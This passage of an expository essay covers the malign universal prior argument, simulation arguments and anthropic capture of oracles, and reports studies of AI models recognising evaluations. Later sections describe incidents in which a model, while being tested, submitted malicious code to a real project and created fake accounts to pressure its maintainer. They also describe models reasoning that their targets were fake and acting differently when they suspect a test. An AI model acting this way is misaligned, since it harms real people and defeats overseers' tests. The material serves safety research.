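For example, if the person uses the prior to decide what software to run next, the simulators could try to get a copy of themselves chosen.

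Xu argues that a program that predicts well and then cheats need not be longer than one that only predicts well, because nobody has to write the cheating into the program. The program contains only the laws and starting conditions of a world, and the plan to cheat develops inside that world, as human plans did in ours.

### The comparison in bits

Cole Wyeth studies AIXI, a theoretical agent that uses Solomonoff induction to choose its actions. In *Responses to all criticisms of AIXI* (2025), Wyeth objected that the hypothesis of being in a simulation makes a theory more complex without helping it explain anything. Wei Dai replied that the two programs might be almost equally long. In *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument* (2025), Wyeth quoted this reply and accepted that Christiano's argument is not obviously wrong.

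Dai supposes that the two worlds have the same laws but may have different starting conditions. The lengths of the programs are then

real world: K(laws) + K(our starting conditions) + K(pointer to the predictor)

rival world: K(laws) + K(rival starting conditions) + K(pointer to the simulation)

where the starting conditions are described to someone who already knows the laws. The simulators and their computers add nothing to the second total, because they appear when the program runs the laws forward.

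The lengths in the table are invented. The rival pointer uses 60 bits to find the simulations, 200 to pick out the one with our starting conditions, 20 to choose the predictor from about a million worth influencing, and 10 to choose the moment when the simulation departs from reality.

| Part of the program | Real world | Rival world |
|---|---|---|
| Laws | 400 | 400 |
| Starting conditions | 200 | 200 |
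| Pointer | 300 | 290 |
| Total | 900 | 890 |

The rival program is ten bits shorter, so it has 2^10, or 1,024, times the weight. Both programs match all the data so far, so Bayesian updating leaves the odds unchanged. If these are the only two hypotheses, the agent gives the false continuation a probability of 99.9%. But if finding the simulations takes 80 bits instead of 60, the odds reverse and the probability falls to 0.1%. Those 20 bits are less information than three typed characters, and switching to another reasonable machine could change the difference in length by much more.

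Dai also claimed that each simulation would have about as much weight as the real world, so that a trillion of them would far outweigh it. This doesn't follow if a program has to pick one simulation from a list, because a longer list requires longer pointers, which reduce the weight of each simulation and cancel the advantage of having more of them, as in the presumptuous philosopher's case. A comment on Wyeth's post makes the same point. If the shortest pointers are addresses in space, however, simulators could increase the total weight of their simulations by filling more of their space with them.

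### A prior that does not expect to be on a computer

A pointer that goes through another world can be shorter because the universal prior contains no assumption about where its data come from. They could come from the inside of a star or a cloud of dust, so a program that simulates the real world must use bits to specify a camera attached to a predicting machine. We would not find that location surprising, since anything that makes predictions about our universe is presumably part of it, but Solomonoff induction, as Wyeth puts it, "does not expect to be 'running on a computer.'"

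The simulators need many fewer bits to specify a location because they run only places where someone makes decisions, which excludes places like the insides of stars. Their program has to choose only among the places they simulate, which takes 20 bits in the example.

Wyeth compares the argument to telling someone that they are unlikely to be a thinking being instead of a rock, and that a creator who wanted thinking beings would explain their luck. Most people would not be persuaded, but Solomonoff induction would give the argument more weight because its prior assigns a low probability to being a thinking being.

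The mathematician Vanessa Kosoy illustrates the same weakness with a story in a review published with Xu's post. Wizards summon a very intelligent being to save their world. It soon understands the world's physics, but it can't explain why it is the summoned being and not a wizard, a milkmaid or some water in the sea. It then works out that many simple universes contain civilisations that would want to simulate exactly its point of view. This explains its position, so it decides that the simulators are its true summoners and sets out to do what they want.

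Kosoy thinks the problem would affect any powerful agent that prefers simple explanations, treats its own observations as the thing to be explained, and can reason about what other civilisations would simulate. Xu had suggested that the problem might not matter in practice because the universal prior is hard to compute. If Kosoy is right, a prior that is easier to compute could have the same problem.

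But the simulators' advantage disappears if "a machine making an important prediction" has a short definition. The program for the real world could then use that definition as its pointer and would not need a second world. So the argument works only if it takes fewer bits to specify a world in which intelligence evolves than to define intelligence directly, and nobody knows whether it does.

### Estimates of the complexities

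Xu tries to estimate how many bits the simulators' world would need, using Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that turn on and off according to simple rules. Programmers competing to write the shortest code have implemented it in 6 to 96 bytes, depending on the language, and Xu puts the information in the 6-byte version at about 4 bytes. Xu guesses that a starting pattern that leads to intelligent life might fit in an 8-by-8 square of cells, which takes 8 bytes, and that a rule for reading the output might take 2 more. Xu puts the total at around 16 bytes and considers anything from 10 to 1,000 bytes reasonable.

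By comparison, Xu thinks the data would have to contain at least a megabyte of information to show that someone is using a particular version of the universal prior for an important decision. Any program that matches the data would then be at least that long, and the description of the simulators' world would be a tiny part of it. This shows that the simulators would fit inside such a program, but not that their program would be shorter than the one for the real world.

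To compare the two, suppose first that the simulators tried to predict every possible stream of data in proportion to its weight in the universal prior. Their program would then be longer than the honest one by the full cost of their own world. They save bits only by ignoring streams they don't care about:

simulators win if: bits saved by ignoring streams > bits needed for their world and its output

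Xu guesses that between one universe in a million and one in a billion uses a version of the prior that suits the simulators, and that one decision in a thousand is important. Together these restrictions save 30 to 40 bits. A world of 16 bytes takes 128 bits to specify, so on these figures the simulators fall short by about 90 to 100 bits.

They could still win by ignoring streams that nobody feeds to a universal prior. If fewer than one stream in about 10^30 is fed to such a prior, they save another 100 bits. That seems possible, since it takes about 800 bits to specify any point in the observable universe, and almost none of those points has a predictor attached. But the honest program can also save some of these bits if computers or cameras have short descriptions, so Xu's figures are compatible with either result.

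The saving also depends on how few important predictors there are. If every camera in the universe fed data to a universal prior, and the simulators cared about all of them equally, they would need as many bits as anyone else to pick out yours. They would need far fewer to pick out the first machine to use the prior for a very important decision.

### What the simulators' world would need

Wyeth lists several conditions that the rival world has to meet:

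- **It must be simple, and intelligence must evolve in it.** If the program had to describe intelligence explicitly, it could use the same description to point to the real predictor.
- **Intelligence must appear fairly early.** A pointer to a very late time may take many bits, a problem noticed by the researcher Abram Demski. Xu notes that some enormous numbers have short descriptions, and that the honest program also has to locate a camera built billions of years after the Big Bang. Wyeth thinks the simple solutions tend to violate the first condition.
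- **Its inhabitants must care about worlds they can't causally affect.** Wyeth suspects that caring about all mathematically possible worlds is a philosophical mistake.
- **They must have a great deal of computing power to spare.** Xu replies that they could use the results of one expensive study to influence many worlds, and that some universes may allow much more computing than ours.
- **They may have to coordinate with other simulators.** Otherwise, civilisations with opposite goals could cancel each other out.

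Xu offers two answers to the last problem. The first is that weight falls so steeply with length that the simplest world might dominate any particular decision. The second is that if 100 civilisations had equal weight, each could act with probability 1% and leave the rest to the others. Each would lose only about 7 bits by doing this.

The world the simulators want to influence should also be computable and preferably simple, since otherwise they would need many more simulations to include it. Its inhabitants must be able to work out something about the simulators, which matters for an agent that has to approximate the prior by reasoning about it.

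The argument can hold even if few worlds meet all these conditions, because the universal prior includes every program. A suitable world only has to exist and have a short description. If one simple world in ten meets each of six independent conditions, specifying a world that meets all six takes about 20 bits. That is too few to rule out the simulators in general, though it would be enough to reverse the odds in the table.

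The simulators also have to specify when to depart from reality. Wyeth argues that moments with short descriptions must become rare as history gets longer, because there are fewer than 2,048 descriptions of ten bits or less. With the code used earlier for room numbers, all departures planned for the 1,024th prediction or later have a combined weight of 1/1,024. An agent whose world kept continuing normally would therefore come to doubt that anyone would interfere.

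Wyeth adds that this reassurance could take many years. Simulators who wanted to influence one decision would not alter routine predictions, so correct routine predictions would be no evidence against them. The decision might also have a short description, such as "the first time this machine designs its successor", and would not need a number to identify it.

### Whether anyone could simulate a user of the prior

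The universal prior cannot be computed, as *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (2022) emphasises, so no scientist or AI system can use it. In *Am I confused about the malign universal prior argument*, the blogger nostalgebraist (2024) asks how the simulators could then study people who use it. The simulators live inside a computer program, so they can only simulate people who use a computable approximation to the prior.

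This seems to leave the simulators with no useful target. Anyone who designs a practical method will favour fast programs, because a program that simulates billions of years of history would take too long to run. The simulators' own program is short but extremely slow, so it would have much weight in the universal prior and little in the practical method. The simulators can therefore affect the universal prior, which nobody uses, but they may not be able to affect the methods people do use, even though they can study them.

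nostalgebraist also describes a problem with timing. If the approximation runs the simulators' program, a complete simulation of its user contains a slower simulation of the simulators themselves. By the time they reach the moment when the user reads their output, that moment may be far in their own past.

A reader replied that the simulators wouldn't need a complete simulation. If a government recruits ten experts, one of them can guess how it will decide whom to trust and exploit that guess without building a copy of the government. Chess programs similarly choose good moves using rough models of their opponents. nostalgebraist answered that small errors may grow when each model contains a cruder model of the same situation, and that nobody had shown that they stay small.

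The objection seems strong against the original story, in which simulators read a victim's exact data from a simulation. It is weaker against a looser version in which they guess what kinds of decisions people make and what data they have. But the data may run to billions of bits, and every wrong guess about it eliminates some of the simulators' programs. Rough reasoning might be enough to choose a target but could not reproduce a detailed video recording.

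### Why good predictions on average are not enough

Solomonoff induction has a strong guarantee that might appear to rule out manipulation. Suppose a program of K bits generates the true data. That program alone gives the data a weight of 2^−K, so for any amount of data x,

M(x) ≥ 2^−K, and therefore −log₂ M(x) ≤ K

The left side of the second inequality is the total error, measured in bits. An outcome with a probability of 1/2 adds one bit, and one with a probability of 1/1,024 adds ten. The agent's total error can never exceed K, however long it keeps predicting.

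In the example, K is 900. When the simulators' program departs from reality, the agent gives the true continuation a probability of about 1/1,025, which adds only ten bits to its total error. The bound would allow 90 such errors. If the agent makes a million perfect predictions and then this mistake, its average error is 0.00001 bits per prediction, even if the mistake destroys everything the agent was meant to protect.

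The bound limits the number of confident errors but not when they happen. In the comments on Wyeth's post, one reader cited a bound of this kind as evidence that induction is safe. Another replied that a program with its own goals could stay well within the bound by choosing when to make its mistakes, and offered about $400 for an argument that the bounds rule this out. The first reader had no argument that the bound would prevent one well-timed error.

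More training data helps only if there is enough of it, and nobody can calculate how much is enough. In another review of Xu's post, the researcher John Wentworth points out that any program that predicts worse than the true one eventually loses its influence. With enough data, the simulators would lose theirs if they departed even once from the true program's predictions in a way the data would expose.

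The guarantee also assumes that a computable process generates the data, as *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) states. If the agent's predictions affect what happens next, its world contains its own uncomputable reasoning, so the assumption fails. Wentworth concludes that the malign programs are a symptom of a more general problem with agents that are part of the world they predict, and expects a solution to that problem to remove the malign programs.

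According to a reply to Wentworth, manipulation requires only an important decision without feedback and programs that can recognise such decisions. The agent may never learn what would have happened if it had chosen differently, or may learn only after it is too late to recover. Until then, the simulators can predict perfectly and lose no weight. Training data would protect the agent only if it included decisions that the simulators could not distinguish from the real one.

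### Limits on running time

The first reader in that exchange recommended a version of induction that a computer can run. It gives equal weight to all programs up to length N and stops each one after T steps. Its total error exceeds that of any sufficiently short and fast predictor by at most about that predictor's complexity in bits. This is the same kind of bound, so it also allows one disastrous mistake.

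The time limit makes the original attack harder. If the predictor runs every program of up to 1,000 bits for T steps each, copying its entire calculation takes more than 10^301 × T steps, but each program inside it can run for only T steps. The simulators therefore could not copy the whole process and would have to find shortcuts.

A realistic limit would also exclude any program that simulates our universe from the beginning. The remaining programs would be approximations, and some of the best might be general methods for finding good predictors. A critic in the same discussion worried that such a program could have goals of its own. This would not require another universe, because the program could predict well until a mistake was useful to it. The reader who proposed the method replied, without proof, that a program can almost always be written more briefly than a general predictor that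 has to find and run it. The critic disagreed, also without proof, arguing that the description of a moderately complex world can easily be longer than the description of a general method for learning about it.

The speed prior reduces a program's weight gradually instead of imposing a fixed limit. The version Xu describes adds a penalty equal to the logarithm of the program's running time, so a program that runs for 10^60 steps would lose about 200 bits. This penalty could easily eliminate the influence of a civilisation that took billions of years to evolve, but it would also apply to a benign simulation of cosmic history. Xu cites Evan Hubinger's argument that fast programs can be malign too, because a fast program may find its answer by running a search that produces something with different goals.

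### Refusing to be influenced

Some readers of Wyeth's post thought a better decision theory would solve the problem. Simulators have a reason to imitate an agent's data only if doing so will change what the agent does. If they can predict that the agent will ignore them in every case, they won't run the simulation, and the agent can safely give the hypothesis a low probability.

The reply is that the agent needs a model of its situation before it can apply any decision theory, and that model comes from the prior. To the agent, a malign hypothesis would be an ordinary belief about the world. Its model might suddenly predict, with no reference to simulators, that every available action except one will lead to disaster. The agent can't ignore its beliefs just because they are inconvenient, and any suspicion that someone has tampered with them must also come from the prior.

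The defender answered that an agent could ask what its model would predict if its own policy did not respond to simulators. Both sides acknowledged that nobody has a precise theory of such questions. This approach seems most useful when simulators openly offer rewards or make threats, because the agent can then recognise the bargain and refuse it. It seems to help much less when an agent uses the prior only to forecast the weather or to learn what its operators want, because the predictions themselves would be false.

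An agent that considers only the effects of its own actions could also be manipulated. One comment imagines that 99.9% of an agent's copies are in simulations that will reward them for obeying. The agent should then obey, because it is probably one of those copies and obeying would cause the reward. A reply points out that the agent would learn something if the promised reward failed to arrive. But threats could stay credible for longer, since an agent that always obeys never finds out whether they were real. And if a single act of obedience were irreversible, the agent would learn too late to change its decision.

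Wyeth's own guess is that the universal prior probably isn't malign in practice, although the formal possibility remains.

### What strategy adds to the cosmological failures

A rule for weighting observers can look neutral but favour observers nobody had in mind when choosing it. The proper-time cutoff puts nearly all the weight on very young observers, and indifference can put it on Boltzmann brains. Similarly, the malign prior gives simulated copies of an agent weight that the designer meant for the agent in the real world.

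Orderly experience counts against being a Boltzmann brain, and the background temperature counted against the proper-time cutoff. But the simulators have a reason to make their copies convincing, so a manipulative program would match every observation until the decision they wanted to influence.

The importance of the agent's decision also matters, because simulators would choose to copy a head of state over a milkmaid. In cosmology, a random fluctuation is no more likely to copy the head of state if their memories are equally complex. An agent could therefore become more exposed to manipulation as its operators gave it more power.

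Finally, simulators, unlike Boltzmann brains, could respond to the rule that people use to count them. They could search for predictors whose machine gives their own world a short program. If a designer switched to another machine, a different civilisation might gain the advantage. Xu mentions choosing the machine by a process so detailed that simulating it would take a lot of computation, which would make the search harder. If nobody used the universal prior for important decisions, simulators would have nothing to gain by manipulating it.

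## Reasoning about being in a simulation or a test

Simulators who want to manipulate the universal prior need a world with a short description. Influencing an ordinary agent may require much less. If the agent believes that most minds in its position are simulated, it has reason to think it is simulated too, and to care about what the simulators want.

### Bostrom's simulation argument

Bostrom published the best-known version of this reasoning in 2003. He assumed that simulated people could be conscious and that a technologically mature civilisation would have more than enough computing power to run ancestor simulations, which reproduce the mental lives of people who lived earlier in its history. He estimated that simulating all of human history would take at most about 10^36 operations. A computer the size of a planet could perform about 10^42 operations per second, enough to simulate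 that history a million times every second.

Among people with experiences broadly like ours, the simulated share is then

f_sim = (f_p × f_i × N) ÷ (f_p × f_i × N + 1)

Here f_p is the fraction of civilisations at our stage that reach technological maturity, f_i is the fraction of mature civilisations that want to run ancestor simulations, and N is the average number of simulations each of those civilisations runs. Suppose both fractions are only 1% and N is a million. The product of all three is 100, so about 99% of people like us are simulated.

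Since N is probably enormous, the simulated share can be small only if one of the fractions is close to zero. Bostrom concluded that at least one of three things is true: almost no civilisations reach maturity, almost no mature civilisations run many ancestor simulations, or we are almost certainly simulated. He originally suggested dividing our credence evenly among the three, and in 2008 he put the probability that we are simulated at around 20%.

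In a thesis chapter on the argument, Carlsmith notes a gap in the formula, which assumes that civilisations that run simulations start out with as many people as those that don't. Suppose one civilisation has 10 early inhabitants and simulates its history 1,000 times, while another has a billion and runs no simulations. The formula gives the simulated share of people as 500/501, but the true share is about 1 in 100,000.

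Going from the fraction of people who are simulated to your own credence that you are simulated requires a further assumption, which Bostrom called a bland indifference principle. Under this principle, if a fraction x of people with human-type experiences are simulated, and nothing about your own experiences makes them more or less likely to be simulated than anyone else's, your credence in being simulated should be x. The principle has to cover people with different experiences, not only exact duplicates, because even a detailed ancestor simulation would probably not reproduce any real person's experiences exactly.

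### Evidence that may itself be simulated

Bostrom's estimates of computing power are based on physics and neuroscience as we know them. If we are simulated, the computers running the simulation are in a world we have never observed, and we may be able to infer little about them from our evidence.

Suppose you are 99% sure that the estimates are right and, if they are, you think there is a one in three chance that you are simulated. Suppose the remaining 1% goes to being simulated in a world where the estimates are wrong. Your credence in being simulated is then 34%, including 33 percentage points from worlds where the estimates are right. So if you learned that you were simulated, you would be 97% sure that the estimates were right, even though they described a world you had never seen.

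A related objection is that the simulation argument relies on science selectively. Ancestor simulations need relatively little computation only because they leave things out. Bostrom supposed that the simulators would skip the inside of the Earth, compress distant stars, and edit the memories of anyone who noticed a mistake. But our evidence that the stars are real is at least as good as our evidence about planet-sized computers. If we trust both, we can conclude that we are not in one of these simplified simulations.

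Carlsmith thinks these objections may have answers, but he prefers a version of the argument that avoids them by making no claim about computing power. It applies to any class of observers that meets three conditions:

- You know that you belong to the class.
- If that were all you knew, and a fraction x of the class were simulated, your credence in being simulated would be x.
- The rest of your evidence is equally likely whether you are simulated or not.

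He illustrates the last condition with ten people in identical white rooms, nine of them simulated. Each has a different number on their hand, drawn at random from 1 to 10. If you see a 3 on yours, your credence that you are simulated stays at 90%, because a simulated person was as likely to get the 3 as an unsimulated one.

So you cannot give much credence to being unsimulated in a world where nearly everyone in your class is simulated. If you give a 20% credence to there being 999,999 simulated people for every unsimulated one, you can give at most a millionth of that 20%, or one in five million, to being an unsimulated person in such a world.

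Someone could reject the last condition by saying that an unsimulated person who looks at real stars has better evidence than a simulated person who only seems to. Carlsmith answers with a case in which a scientist is about to press a button. If the scientist is unsimulated, the button will create a billion simulated people, each with the same experience of being about to press it. In the scientist's place, Carlsmith would not feel comfortable assuming that he was the original, even if a slightly faulty scanner made each simulated person see a different pattern of faint specks of light.

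### Which belief should give way

The constraint rules out some combinations of beliefs but doesn't determine which of the others to hold. Suppose you began with a 20% credence that most people like you are simulated, but almost no credence that you are simulated yourself. You could, as Bostrom did, keep the 20% and accept that you are probably simulated if most people like you are. You could also decide that large numbers of simulations will never exist, but that resembles the scientist concluding that the button must be broken because he is sure he is real.

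The philosopher Teruji Thomas argues for a more extreme result. Suppose that, if you are unsimulated, there is a 99% chance that no simulations exist and a 1% chance that simulated people outnumber unsimulated people by a billion to one. In the second case, you must be a billion times as likely to be simulated as unsimulated. That case accounts for 1% of the total probability that you are unsimulated, so overall you are at least 10 million times as likely to be simulated as unsimulated, and you should be practically certain that you are simulated.

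Carlsmith accepts the arithmetic but not the 1%. He argues that people who arrived at that figure had not yet considered the simulation argument, which gives them a reason to lower it. He does not claim to know what our credences should end up being. He also thinks the argument applies to more than the human ancestors Bostrom discusses, perhaps to any creature that seems to live early in its civilisation's history. If so, there is no obvious reason why it would not apply to an artificial agent.

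### Anthropic capture without a universal prior

Anthropic capture means influencing an agent by making it believe it is probably inside a simulation that the influencer controls. The 2024 forum post *“The Solomonoff Prior is Malign” is a special case of a simpler argument* claims that the malign universal prior is one example, and that the danger doesn't depend on program lengths.

In the post's story, an alien civilisation demands territory, and humanity consults a superintelligent oracle that only makes honest predictions. Humanity asks whether the president, looking back in ten years, will approve of having gone to war or of having given in. By any normal forecast, humanity would win the war and the president would approve of having fought.

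The oracle then considers whether it is in a simulation. Simulating an oracle and its inputs takes much less computation than simulating a planet, so there could be millions of simulated oracles for every real one facing such a choice. The most obvious reason to run these simulations is to influence real oracles that reason this way. The oracle guesses that the aliens' values are more common among possible simulators than human values are. It therefore predicts that the simulators will show it a president who approves if it recommends surrender and disapproves if it recommends war.

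The people who follow this advice may have good reason to disagree with it. A farmer whose planet goes to the aliens can point out that nobody would simulate a farmer's whole life just to fool an oracle. But as far as the oracle can tell, the farmer exists only as one sentence of input. The two have different evidence about where they are, so an honest oracle can give its users an answer that is wrong for them.

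If the universe is infinite, the oracle needs a measure, such as the universal prior, to weight its possible locations. Under the universal prior, the hypothesis that it is in a simulation gains weight from the short description of the simulators' world rather than from the number of copies they run.

One critic agreed that the post correctly generalised the malign-prior argument but doubted that the reasoning applies to us, to oracles or to the universal prior, because it is easy to get the weights wrong when arguing informally. The post's author still considered the ordinary simulation argument strong but had low confidence in the claim that most simulations of an oracle exist to influence it. According to the post, this probably won't matter in practice for some time, because there are more ordinary reasons not to rely on an oracle.

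### Weighing stakes against credence

The post attributes the oracle's mistake mainly to the question it was asked. It was asked for a prediction, which doesn't account for how much depends on the choice if the oracle is real. The decision could then determine who controls a large part of the universe, whereas in a simulation that takes little compute, it affects only the few resources the simulators have set aside.

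Suppose there are 999 simulated oracles for every real one, so the oracle's credence in being real is 0.001. Let the stakes be 1 in a simulation and a million in reality. The weights on the two cases are then

real: 0.001 × 1,000,000 = 1,000

simulated: 0.999 × 1 ≈ 1

The real case therefore counts for about 1,000 times as much as the simulated one, even though the oracle is almost certain that it is simulated. In general, the real case matters more whenever its stakes exceed the simulated stakes by a factor greater than the odds of being simulated, which here are 999 to 1.

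To apply these weights to the oracle's choice, suppose that in reality the president would approve of war with 90% probability and of surrender with 20%, while the simulators always show approval after surrender and never after war.

| Basis for the advice | War | Surrender |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of seeing approval | 0.09% | 99.92% |
| Approval weighted by stakes | 900 | 201 |

If the oracle used only the probabilities, the simulators would not need to agree on which action to reward. If some rewarded surrender and the rest rewarded war, the oracle would favor surrender once 50.04% of the simulations rewarded it, because the real world contributes so little to the prediction.

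Weighting by stakes makes manipulation harder but still possible. With the same stakes, simulators would need about 700,000 simulations for every real oracle to reverse the advice. They could instead keep to 999 simulations and convince the oracle that each one mattered about 700 times as much, perhaps by promising a reward outside the simulation. An agent that believed every such promise could be manipulated this way instead of through the number of simulations.

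As with the copying coin, the designer must avoid counting the copies twice. If the oracle used a credence of 0.999 and then added up the results in all 999 simulations, the simulated case would have a weight of about 998, almost equal to that of the real case. Choosing one policy for all the copies is a way to avoid this.

The post applies the same reasoning to everyday life. The author gives a decent probability to being in a short simulation that will end with a thank-you message in the sky, but would refuse a $100 bet on seeing it, because the winnings would be worthless if the message appeared. This reasoning works for someone who wants to do good on a large scale. The author has no good answer for people who care only about what happens to themselves, because the simulated case may matter just as much to them.

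### When doubt makes an agent careful

In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom suggested that such doubts could be useful. An AI that could overpower its makers might still cooperate with them because it thought it was probably in a simulation that rewarded cooperation. He had in mind an AI that needed only limited resources to satisfy its goals.

If the AI wants only a modest reward, a simulated reward may be as good as a real one. The stakes are then equal, so an AI with 99.9% credence that it is simulated should act as if it is. But if the AI wants as many resources as possible, the real case again counts for 1,000 times as much, and it should act as though nobody were watching. The weighting that protects an agent from hostile simulators also removes this reason for restraint.

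An agent that holds back because it fears simulators is vulnerable to anyone who can influence its beliefs about them. Its makers would hope that it imagined simulators who value cooperation with humans, but a rival could try to persuade it that the simulators want something else. The rival might not need to run any simulations to do this.

Doubt about whether its situation is real can also make an agent less careful, because harm to a simulated person may seem not to matter, or not to be harm at all. Suppose an action gains the agent 1 unit of value whether or not the people affected are real, but does 1,000 units of harm if they are. An agent that is 99% sure they are not real should still refrain, because the expected harm is 10 units. The action would look worthwhile only if the agent were more than 99.9% sure.

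### Tests are easier to count than universes

Today's AI models face a more ordinary version of the problem. Developers and governments test them in invented situations, and a model may have to work out whether it is being tested or used for real.

Unlike cosmic duplicates, tests are finite in number, and someone could roughly count them. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search of about 481 million transcripts, mostly from testing and training, for signs that a model had reached the internet. Somebody also decided to put the model in each test, so a model that wonders whether it is being tested is uncertain about an ordinary past event, which even Adlam thinks can have a probability.

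Tests also contain clues that can distinguish them from real use, whereas exact duplicates have the same evidence by definition. Suppose one task in 1,000 is a test, and a certain clue is 10,000 times as common in tests as in real use. Seeing the clue changes the odds from 999 to 1 against a test to about 10 to 1 in favour. In April 2026, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, reported that an agent it had confined to a closed environment had identified the institute by name, inferred who one of its operators was and reconstructed part of its research history, despite precautions.

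Clues can still mislead. Anthropic's search concerned four incidents in which its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. The testers had told Claude it was in a simulation without internet access. But a configuration error had connected it to the real internet, so a model that believed its instructions would have been wrong about where it was.

### What models say about tests

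UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* reported in December 2026 that a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2, one of Anthropic's most capable models, had considered in 96% of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation, which tests whether a model behaves as its developers intend. The accompanying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026), concludes that many of the properties that make models easy to oversee are weakening, some faster than expected.

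The 96% needs to be compared with how often the model raises the possibility of a test in real use, because the figure does not by itself show that the model could recognise one. If the model also raised the possibility in 90% of real tasks, its mentioning a test would hardly change the odds that it was in one. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) measures how often another language model mentions being tested, both in safety tests and in a set of conversations based on WildChat, a collection of real exchanges with chatbots.

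A model can also recognise a test without mentioning it. In late 2025, a pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5 mentioned the possibility of being tested less often than Claude Sonnet 4.5 did, but both could tell tests from real use. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) ran an earlier model, Claude Mythos 5, through 100 simulated hacking challenges. It considered being in an alignment evaluation in only 2% of runs. When they asked it afterwards what the exercise was for, it identified an alignment evaluation 45% of the time. Some of that difference may come from the question, since asking about a task's purpose is itself a clue.

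### Whether the beliefs change what models do

The clearest evidence on this comes from AISI's own testing. In July 2026, AISI gave Mythos 5 a hacking challenge with internet access on and the usual cyber safeguards off. In nine of 43 runs, the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people or organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). In the worst case, it submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer into accepting the code. AISI says no real-world harm resulted.

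During the attack, the model called the people it was targeting "personas". It might have attacked because it sincerely believed they were simulated. Constellation Research's *UK's AISI finds 19 instances* reported that when AISI disclosed the incident in August, it could not yet tell how far the model had believed it was in a fictional test.

Järviniemi and colleagues at AISI tested this explanation by replaying the incident. On long tasks, a model works from a summary of what it has done so far. The researchers took the summary from just before the attack and added as many as 16 pieces of evidence that the maintainer was a real person uninvolved in the test and that the model was on the real internet. They then either let the model continue for up to 50 steps, with a simulator supplying the results of its actions, or asked it directly about the maintainer and the limits of the task.

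With about four additions, Mythos 5 said more often than not that the attack would be harmful and out of bounds. But it still attacked in every run, even with all 16, so changing what it said about its situation did not change its behavior. An explicit instruction not to attack had much more effect, although the model still attacked in 3 of 25 runs.

Five of the six other models in the experiment also frequently attacked in situations where they said, when asked, that attacking would harm real people. Claude Opus 5.5 was the exception, and it may have behaved better partly because it more often suspected an alignment evaluation. The result depends somewhat on how the question was worded. When the models were asked only whether the maintainer was real, just three showed a clear gap between their answers and their behaviour.

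Järviniemi and colleagues think Mythos 5 engaged in something like motivated reasoning. It often inferred that the maintainer was an AI because the project contained a file of instructions for AI coding assistants. But a human who used such assistants would have the same file, so finding it should not have changed the odds. All the clearly invalid arguments the researchers identified favoured the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated, which would have allowed the model to carry on.

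Alternatively, the model's answers may not have reflected the assumptions it was using while it worked. The replay was also a simulation, so a model that doubted the added information would have been right. The researchers believe this did not seriously affect their findings about Mythos 5, but they left GPT-6 Astra out of the replay because it suspected a simulation too often.

GPT-6 Astra did take part in their 100 hacking challenges. The table shows how often four of the eight models tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the exercise, and how often their reasoning described the results of their actions as fabricated.

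| Model | Tried to deliver malicious code | Stated that results were fabricated |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% | under 10% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | 89% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | 24% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | under 10% |

These figures show no simple link between believing the world is fake and attacking it, but the models differ in many other ways, so such a link could still exist.

Such results could also overstate the danger if the model thinks its targets are fake, because it may then do things it would not do to real people. If it thinks someone is judging its behaviour, it may behave better than it otherwise would, and the results could understate the danger.

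The second possibility makes recent improvements hard to interpret. Claude models released after Mythos 5 attacked far less often, but they also suspected far more often that they were in an alignment evaluation. Anthropic found that biased reasoning had declined across its models and attributes this to changes in training. Järviniemi and colleagues say they cannot confidently separate better alignment from greater awareness of being tested. Researchers had the same difficulty in 2025, when training against covert actions greatly reduced them, but part of the improvement came from the models' awareness of being tested.

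Evidence from models' internal activity suggests that such beliefs sometimes affect their choices. Anthropic examined the internal activity of Mythos 5.2 during automated audits and judged that in 43% of the transcripts, the model had treated the situation as a test and let that shape a substantive choice. The figures for three earlier models were between 32% and 36%. But cheema (2026) objects in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that the published results give little indication of whether the choices became better or worse, or by how much.

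Testers can discard the runs in which a model seemed to recognise the test, as the *Beam Model Technical Report* does. This raises a small reference-class problem. Suppose a model misbehaves in 2 of 60 runs where it suspects a test and in 8 of 40 where it doesn't. The misbehaviour rate is 10% overall but 20% in the remaining runs. If suspicion made the model behave better, 20% is the better estimate for real use. If the model became suspicious mainly in scenarios that gave it little reason to misbehave, 20% may be too high.

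Anthropic's constitution for Claude, a document describing how the model should behave, asks it to act consistently whether or not it thinks it is being tested, and says it is prudent to "behave as if the consequences may be real". This rule is sensible when a real mistake would be much worse than a wasted test. But Mythos 5 attacked even in situations where it said, when asked, that the consequences would be real. A designer would have to check both whether the model's stated beliefs are accurate and whether they affect its actions.

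## Choosing a policy instead of a self-locating probability

An agent that might be any of several copies can ask what would happen if all of them acted the same way, without deciding how likely it is to be each one. Wei Dai suggested this on the mailing list where he had earlier proposed UDASSA. Dai (2001), in *no need for anthropic reasoning*, imagines an oracle, a machine without feelings that answers questions to achieve some goal. The oracle simulates every possible world, finds all the instances of itself about to answer the same question, and works out what would follow if they all gave a particular answer. It then gives the answer with the best results.

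Most proposed reference classes would exclude such a machine, yet it can still choose well. Dai concluded that people could use the same procedure. Someone betting on a coin knows that indistinguishable instances of them exist in worlds where it landed heads and in worlds where it landed tails. They only have to compare what happens if all these instances accept the bet with what happens if they all refuse.

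### From weighting observers to choosing a policy

Dai (2009), in *Towards a New Decision Theory*, turned this idea into a design for an AI. The input to the AI's decision algorithm is everything the AI remembers and perceives. The designer gives the algorithm a list of programs, each representing a world that might be real, and a utility function over the ways those programs could run. The algorithm looks for every place where one of the programs would call it with its current input, and chooses the output with the best expected consequences across all of them.

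In a later version, which McAllister (2011), in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, writes as a formula, the agent chooses a whole policy f, meaning a rule that assigns an action to every possible input, before it receives any input at all:

EU(f) = sum of M(f, E) × U(E) over all outcomes E

Here M(f, E) is the probability of outcome E if the agent follows f, and U(E) is the value of that outcome. When the agent receives an input, it looks up the action that the best policy assigns to that input. The approach is called updateless because the agent never revises its probabilities for the worlds. Worlds in which it would not have received this input still count in the comparison if its choice makes a difference to them.

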